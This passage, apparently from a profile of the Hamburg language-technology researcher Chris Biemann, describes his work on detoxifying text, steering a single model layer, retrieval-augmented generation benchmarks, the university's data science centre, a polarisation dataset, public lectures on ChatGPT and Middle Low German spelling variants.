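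The team tested 17 models, counting Qwen3-235B twice because they also ran it as a reasoning model. The others included GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Stronger models have appeared since. Four of the results, in per cent, show the trade-off:

| Model | Rewrites judged non-toxic | Offensive words removed | Tone kept | Too polite |
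|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 97.5 | 67.2 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 98.3 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| o1 | 72.9 | 94.5 | 56.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.1 | 83.4 | 43.4 | 21.5 |

o1 was rarely too polite, but more of its rewrites still counted as toxic. Llama 3 8B had both faults. The tone matters to readers: in 100 comparisons, annotators preferred the rewrite that kept the emotion 79 times.

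The exact figures are less certain for two reasons. The program used to rate tone was trained on ToxiRewriteCN itself, so its ratings were not independent. Wang and colleagues also found that long dialogues were the hardest case, with less than 56 per cent of the output from GPT-4o and Qwen-Max non-toxic, but these dialogues make up only 2.2 per cent of the data, or about 34 examples.

### Steering a model from one layer

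Wang and Biemann also tried to change what a language model produces, rather than rewrite offensive text afterwards. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the vectors for the words. To adapt a model with less computation, developers often leave it unchanged and train small added modules, either in every layer or in the last one. *CogSteer* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed changing a single layer near the middle. Biemann was the last of seven authors on the paper, which appeared at a conference in 2025.

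The CogSteer team looked to the middle layers because of data on eye movements. Psychologists had recorded how long people looked at each word and when they went back to reread. The team reduced each layer's vector for a word to a single number and calculated how closely these numbers followed the reading measures. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the match was closest in the middle third of the layers, with a lower peak near the end. The team took this as a sign that the models combine grammar and meaning mostly in the middle layers. The eye data only narrowed the search, so the team tested the candidate layers on a small set of examples and kept the one that scored best.

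On eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, changing one layer gave these averages:

| Model | All layers | One layer | Training time compared with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 77.1 | 75.8 | 39% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.7 | 80.5 | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.3 | 83.2 | 69% |

The single-layer version trained about 3 per cent as many added parameters (the adjustable numbers in the modules) as the version that changed all layers. Its gain in accuracy depends heavily on one task, RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Mistral scored 52.3 on RTE with all layers changed, which is close to guessing, and 81.0 with one layer changed. Without RTE, the single-layer version's lead shrinks from about 6 points to under 3 with Mistral and disappears with Llama (81.4 against 81.6).

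CogSteer can also steer a model while it writes. The team first trained a deliberately toxic copy. At the chosen layer, they compared the vectors *v* that the attention mechanism uses to pass information between words. The difference between the toxic copy's vector and the original's, Δ*v*, points towards toxic language, so the program moves the original the other way:

*v*′ = *v* − (1 + ‖Δ*v*‖)<sup>α</sup> Δ*v*

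Here α sets the strength of the push, and the factor in brackets makes it stronger where the two models differ more. The program then rescales *v*′ to the length of *v*, so that only the direction changes.

The team gave the models 2,122 prompts likely to draw out toxic text, had each write 25 continuations per prompt, and averaged the scores of the most toxic continuation for each prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 2 7B scored 0.87 after toxic training in one layer and 0.59 with steering. The drop is large, but the model had been made toxic on purpose, and 0.59 is still high. The best layer to steer differed between models. The middle layer worked much better than the last for Llama and slightly better for GPT-2, while for Mistral, two late layers, including the last, did slightly better than the middle one.

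### Answering from documents

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or omit a company's internal files. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step first fetches documents, and the model answers from them. Biemann works on RAG with Jan Strich and with Martin Semmann of the university's data science centre, the HCDS.

Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation on financial reports that mix text and tables in *T²-RAGBench*. Biemann was fourth of five authors, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2026. Earlier datasets gave the model the right page, so questions could refer to "the revenue" without naming the company. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite 23,088 such questions, adding details such as the company and year. In a sample, experts found that over 90 per cent of the new questions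 had a single answer even without the page, compared with about 12 per cent of the old ones. The benchmark's 7,318 documents are divided into three groups, which the team tested separately, so the search step had to find the right document among the 1,806 to 2,789 in the question's group.

Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, ran a similar comparison on eight sets of conversations, where a question may be as short as "And when was that?" Biemann was third of four authors. Both teams started with plain vector search, which fetches the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's, and compared it with more elaborate methods:

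- Hybrid search adds BM25, a keyword score that gives rare words more weight.
- Reranking has a second program sort the first results again.
- HyDE has the language model invent an answer and searches for documents that resemble it.
- Query rewriting has the model rephrase the question first.

The table gives results for the financial reports and three of the eight conversation sets. The financial results are percentages of correct numbers from Llama 3.3 70B. The conversation results are F1 scores from the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and they measure how far the words in an answer overlap with those in a reference answer.

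| Method | Financial reports | CoQA | TopiOCQA | INSCIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5.1 | 28.9 | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| Plain vector search | 35.8 | 58.3 | 33.9 | 19.2 |
| Hybrid search | 40.9 | 67.3 | 34.0 | 19.1 |
| Reranking | 30.5 | 74.7 | 34.2 | 19.1 |
| HyDE | 33.6 | 71.3 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Query rewriting | not tested | 47.5 | 26.9 | 16.7 |
| Correct document supplied | 72.7 | 83.9 | 59.0 | 37.2 |

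For the financial reports, hybrid search was best on average, and a second model, QwQ-32B, gave almost the same result. Keywords probably helped because company names and years are exact words. A method that searched summaries but gave the model the full documents did better on two of the three groups of questions, but hybrid search had the best average because of its lead on the third and largest group. Hybrid search put the right document among the top three only 49 per cent of the time.

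The scoring ignored minus signs and powers of ten, so a true figure of 250 would match an answer of 2.5 or −250. That makes sense when one table is in thousands and another in millions, but it would also accept a loss reported as a profit.

The size of the collection made a great difference in the conversational datasets. CoQA has 499 passages to search, while TopiOCQA has 169,231. Plain search seldom found the right passage in TopiOCQA, and the answers were no better than with no documents. HyDE helped there, perhaps because an invented answer contains words that a short follow-up question leaves out. It did worse than plain search on the financial reports, where the model had to generate something like a page of text and tables.

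Query rewriting scored lower than using no retrieval on TopiOCQA, INSCIT and QReCC. Alushi and colleagues suggest that changes of topic may be the cause. But the search ranked the right passage almost exactly as well with query rewriting as without it on all eight datasets, so the problem probably arose later, when the model wrote its answer.

Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, showed the same pattern. Stronger models have since appeared and would probably score higher, especially on reading tables and doing arithmetic, but they would still depend on the search step for any fact they had not learned in training.

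## The Hamburg data science centre, public talks on ChatGPT and present posts, 2021 to 2026

Many of Biemann's recent co-authors, including Jan Strich, Klejda Alushi, Xintong Wang and Seid Muhie Yimam, also work at the university's data science centre, the HCDS. Universität Hamburg founded it on 1 December 2021 as the House of Computing and Data Science, with Biemann as director. Biemann wrote in *House of Computing and Data Science founded* (2021) that it was to serve the sciences and the humanities, both at the university and at other research institutions in the region. In July 2024 it became the Hub of Computing and Data Science. Janis-Marie Paul, who handles the centre's communications, explained in *New Name, Same Mission* (2024) that the new name was meant to stress its role as a meeting point for research and development.

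### How the centre works

Some academic fields use digital methods far more than others. Schöning-Stierand, Semmann and Biemann (2024) illustrated this in *House of Computing and Data Science at Universität Hamburg* with an OECD survey of scientific authors. Computer scientists, for instance, used advanced digital tools heavily but did comparatively little to communicate online. The university's other central units already ran the computers and looked after research data. The HCDS was to supply the knowledge of methods that many researchers lacked.

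A researcher usually starts with the centre's advice service. An adviser clarifies the research question, finds out which methods are usual in the field, then sets out what the project needs and suggests solutions. For example, musicologists asked for help collecting song lyrics from the web, and legal scholars wanted to trace chains of citations through settled case law. The centre also teaches programming and does some analyses itself. If a request grows into a larger project, the staff look for shared funding or outside grants. One such project, with researchers in empirical cultural studies, was on discourse analysis, the field the Discourse Analysis Tool Suite serves.

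The advice service mostly applies known methods. In the cross-disciplinary labs, computer scientists or mathematicians work as equal partners with researchers from another discipline, and both sides are supposed to learn something new in their own field. The centre issues calls for proposals for these labs and passes what they learn on to the advice service. In one lab, health economists and the English department tried to predict COVID-19 vaccine uptake from public debate. Another, FLIGHT, brought in neurobiologists, bioinformaticians and pathologists to work on federated learning for health care. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patient records and passes on only the changes to the model, so the records stay at the hospital.

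The centre also supports research software engineering, the work of writing and maintaining the programs that researchers depend on. In June 2026 it held a day of talks on the subject, which drew 65 participants from around 30 institutions and research areas (Paul, *RSE Day 2026 brings Hamburg's Research Software Engineering community together*, 2026). The attendance suggests demand for such meetings but doesn't measure how much the centre's advice improves research.

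In November 2026 the Hub of Computing and Data Science listed 24 staff, not counting student assistants. Biemann's listed duties as scientific director are building regional, national and international networks, preparing large joint research proposals, matching partners for the labs and representing the centre. Martin Semmann, the managing director, also builds networks and works on joint proposals. He advises researchers on data-driven tools, puts them in touch with experts on methods and researches digital transformation.

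Yimam is the technical lead, and Katrin Schöning-Stierand is responsible for the natural sciences and medicine. The centre serves every discipline, but its expertise leans towards Biemann's field, as nine of the staff list natural language processing or language technology among their subjects. Others work on disaster protection, peer-to-peer networks and bioinformatics.

### Polarisation in 22 languages

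*POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset on online polarisation, meaning hostile division between social groups. It contains 110,650 texts in 22 languages, mostly from social media and news forums. Biemann and Semmann are among its 43 authors. Usman Naseem of Macquarie University is the first author, Yimam is the last, and Biemann is third from last. The paper extends the Hamburg work on hate speech in Amharic, one of the 22 languages.

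Annotators first decided whether a text was polarised. If it was, they marked the type, such as political or religious. In 18 of the languages they also marked the rhetorical means, such as stereotyping a group or comparing its members to animals. A text could have several labels. The annotators marked 53 per cent of the texts as polarised, and the share ranged from 11 per cent in Hausa to 91 per cent in Khmer. These figures are a poor measure of how divided the speakers of a language are, because the team had searched for texts with keywords on contentious events and, for some languages, used language models to raise the share of polarised material.

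The six smaller language models that the team trained on the data were much better at recognising polarisation than at identifying its type or rhetorical means. In English, the best scores on these three tasks were 79.6, 43.2 and 49.0 out of 100. In German, they were 69.8, 54.2 and 47.5.

The German scores are hard to interpret because the annotators agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Their agreement score was 0.10, compared with 0.39 for English and 0.83 for Khmer, though the German figure uses a slightly different measure. Naseem and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity rather than mistakes. In one example, all three annotators saw polarisation in a remark hinting that immigrants skip hospital queues, but they disagreed about a question asking whether new citizens should have to wait ten years to vote. Such ambiguity is a good reason to keep the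 disputed texts, but if a text has no agreed answer, a score based on a single correct label partly depends on which annotators the team used.

POLAR won the Best Paper Award at a workshop on event extraction at ACL 2026, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (Paul, 2026). It also received a runner-up award connected with Task 9 of SemEval-2026, a series of shared tasks on word and sentence meaning. Biemann and Semmann also co-wrote the paper on that task, *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026). The main ACL conference had accepted POLAR for its Findings track, a second tier of published papers (Hub of Computing and Data Science, 2026).

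### Explaining ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after the HCDS opened, and Biemann has since explained language models to students, other researchers and the public. In his clearest written account, from June 2023, Biemann (2023) explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT had been trained on huge amounts of internet text split into tokens. From the patterns in which tokens occur, it learns how sentences are built and what words mean in different contexts. As a result, "the model can calculate probabilities for a next token" and so put together an answer.

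Suppose the text so far is "The Elbe flows through". A model might give "Hamburg" a probability of 0.4, "Dresden" 0.3 and "Munich" 0.001. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and calculates new probabilities for the token after that. The probability of a whole text *w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>n</sub> is the product of these steps:

P(*w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>n</sub>) = P(*w*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*w*<sub>n</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>n−1</sub>)

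The tagger in Biemann's thesis did much the same with word classes, but it used only the previous two positions, while a large language model can use thousands of tokens. Both are trained to favour what is likely in the data, and a likely sentence can still be false.

Biemann's text simplifies by equating tokens with words, though many tokens are only parts of words, and by leaving out the later training in which people rate a model's answers. It also describes ChatGPT as based on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The account of next-token prediction still holds for the models behind today's chatbots, although developers now add much more training afterwards.

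He had already discussed the history of the field on the German podcast Digitalgespräch, in an episode released on 16 May 2023. The hosts, Marlene Görger and Petra Gehring, wrote in their introduction, *How computers manage to deal with language independently* (2023), that early attempts to turn language into algorithms failed partly for lack of computing resources and suitable learning methods, but also because theories of meaning were inadequate. They therefore described GPT as the product of a long learning process rather than a sudden invention. They also asked Biemann what was left for computational linguists to do, now that their field seemed to have reached its great goal.

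On 20 June 2023 Biemann gave a lecture at the university called "Where do you come from, ChatGPT?". In the abstract, he promised to trace the path from simple statistics to dialogue systems and to explain what technology and human input these systems require (Biemann, 2023). He also asked what the models still got wrong and which developments were foreseeable, but left the answers for the lecture.

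Biemann began giving the lecture regularly. On 23 September 2024 he opened a three-day conference on AI methods in long-term humanities projects, most of which produce dictionaries or scholarly editions, with a version of it. For that audience, he added the question of what language models mean for studying and preserving cultural heritage, as Paul (2024) announced in *Where do you come from, ChatGPT?* In January 2025 he gave the lecture again in an introductory data science course at the HCDS (Biemann, 2025).

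In March 2024, Biemann gave a more practical interview, *Wie funktioniert eigentlich generative KI?* ("How does generative AI actually work?"), to DDLitLab, a university project on data literacy. The university's centre for teaching and learning, the HUL, later built a 15-minute classroom exercise around it. According to HUL's *gKI Kurz-Input und Experten-Video*, Biemann explains how a model generates words based on their probability, and discusses bias, newer GPT models that cite sources and the use of such tools at university. Students then discuss what they have learned, what remains unclear and what risks they see.

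The HUL warns teachers to check whether the video is still up to date. The part on citations is the most likely to be outdated, since chatbots that search the web and link to their sources are now common. But the Hamburg group found in its own tests of retrieval-augmented generation that a link does not guarantee a correct answer. According to DDLitLab's *genAI community*, Biemann also talked about what people should not use generative AI for in a longer podcast for the same project.

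In July 2026 he was due to speak with Lisa Merten, a researcher at the Hans-Bredow-Institut, on how AI is changing the concept of communication. The university listed the talk in *Entmenschlichung der Diskurse* (2026) ("Dehumanisation of discourse"), a series on communication between people and machines. The Academy of Sciences in Hamburg then chose him to open its winter lecture series on 12 November 2026. The academy's invitation, *KI-STE AUF! Wie funktionieren große Sprachmodelle?* (2026), named Claude and DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT, but its questions were much the same as in 2023. The lecture's title is a pun on *Kiste auf* ("open the box") and KI, the German abbreviation for AI.

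The academy wrote in the invitation that language models can both understand and generate human language, in almost the same words it had used for the 2024 lecture. The hosts of the 2023 podcast were more careful, writing that systems produce output "as if they actually mastered language themselves". Neither wording shows whether a model that predicts text well also understands it, and neither is a direct quotation from Biemann.

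A search found no public statements by Biemann on the wider risks of AI, its regulation or alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). He has spoken about bias and unsuitable uses, but his explanations of how the models work do not indicate his position on those larger questions. When the university presented five of its AI researchers in June 2023, he represented language technology and the philosopher Judith Simon represented ethics.

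### The academy and Middle Low German

Biemann has been a full member of the Academy of Sciences in Hamburg since autumn 2025, when he was one of five new full members and the academy had 145 members in all. Members elect new colleagues for exceptional research. Full members must work in one of four northern German states and take an active part in the academy's business. The academy's announcement credited him with co-authoring more than 400 publications and gave his rank at TU Darmstadt as junior professor (Akademie der Wissenschaften in Hamburg, 2025).

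In January 2026, in addition to holding the Hamburg chair and directing the HCDS, he became joint leader of the academy's project to write a grammar of Middle Low German. He shares the leadership with Ingrid Schröder of Universität Hamburg and Sarah Ihden of the University of Rostock, both specialists in the history of German. The three applied for the funding together. The project has 11.88 million euros, or about 660,000 a year, and is due to run for 18 years, until the end of 2043.

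People in northern Germany spoke and wrote Middle Low German from the 13th to the 17th century. Merchants of the Hanseatic League, a network of trading towns, also used it in their offices from London to Novgorod. No comprehensive grammar of the language meets current scholarly standards, as the academy explained in *Neues Forschungsprojekt „Mittelniederdeutsche Grammatik“ ab Januar 2026* (2025). The new grammar is to draw on a large digital corpus and describe how the language varied by place, period and type of text. The team plans a printed edition and a website with short explanations for students and detailed descriptions, texts and statistics for researchers.

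Biemann had already worked on one of the main difficulties of Middle Low German, its lack of a standard spelling. Because of this, a search for one form of a word in old texts misses the others. Researchers often solve this by converting each old spelling to its modern equivalent, but modern Low German has no standard spelling either. In *Token-based spelling variant detection in Middle Low German texts*, Barteld, Biemann and Zinsmeister (2019) therefore looked for different spellings of the same word without using a modern form as a reference.

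They defined the task with a relation *S* that pairs each word *m*, in a particular meaning and grammatical form, with all its spellings. The variants of a spelling *t* are then

*s*(*t*) = {*v* | there is a word *m* with (*m*, *t*) ∈ *S* and (*m*, *v*) ∈ *S*}

For example, "in" could mean "him", also spelled "ihn", or the preposition "in", also spelled "jn". With only these spellings, *s*(in) = {in, ihn, jn}. In the phrase "in dem seuenden" ("in the seventh"), it has to be the preposition, which rules out "ihn".

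Their program works in three steps. It first generates candidate spelling variants using spelling rules and the number of letters that must change to turn one form into another. "Steit" and "steyt", two spellings of "stands", differ by one letter, but so do many pairs of unrelated words. A classifier then removes unlikely pairs by comparing the word forms alone. Finally, a neural network uses the surrounding words to remove candidates that do not fit the context. A researcher who wants to miss as little as possible can skip one or both filters and accept more false matches. The filters need training on annotated text, whereas Biemann's Leipzig programs were unsupervised.

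The team used a corpus of 32 texts with 200,664 annotated words and kept two texts for the final test. The F1 score for searching rose from 0.39 in earlier work to 0.52. For matching words absent from the training texts with known spellings, it rose from 0.23 to 0.30. Such matches are useful because a tagger has no training examples of an unseen word but can use those of a known variant. However, only 623 of the 1,681 unknown word forms in the test texts had a variant in the training texts, so a perfect program could have helped with only 37 per cent of them.

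These results were a clear improvement, but they are too low for a program to work without human checking. Both test texts came from the same dialect area, North Low Saxon, so they do not show how well the method handles the regional differences the new grammar is meant to describe. Fabian Barteld continued the work in his doctoral thesis, *Dealing with Spelling Variation in Non-Standard Texts* (2022), which Biemann and Heike Zinsmeister supervised. In its announcement, the academy does not say whether the grammar project will use the method.

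Biemann and Zinsmeister, a linguist at Universität Hamburg, worked together again as chairs of KONVENS 2026, a natural language processing conference with roots in the German-speaking countries. Anne Lauscher, a professor of data science at the university, chaired it with them. Their *First call for conference papers* listed the dates as 14 to 17 September. The motto was "Context Matters – NLP beyond text". More than 250 people came to Hamburg for the conference, some from as far away as Guatemala, according to the Hub of Computing and Data Science.
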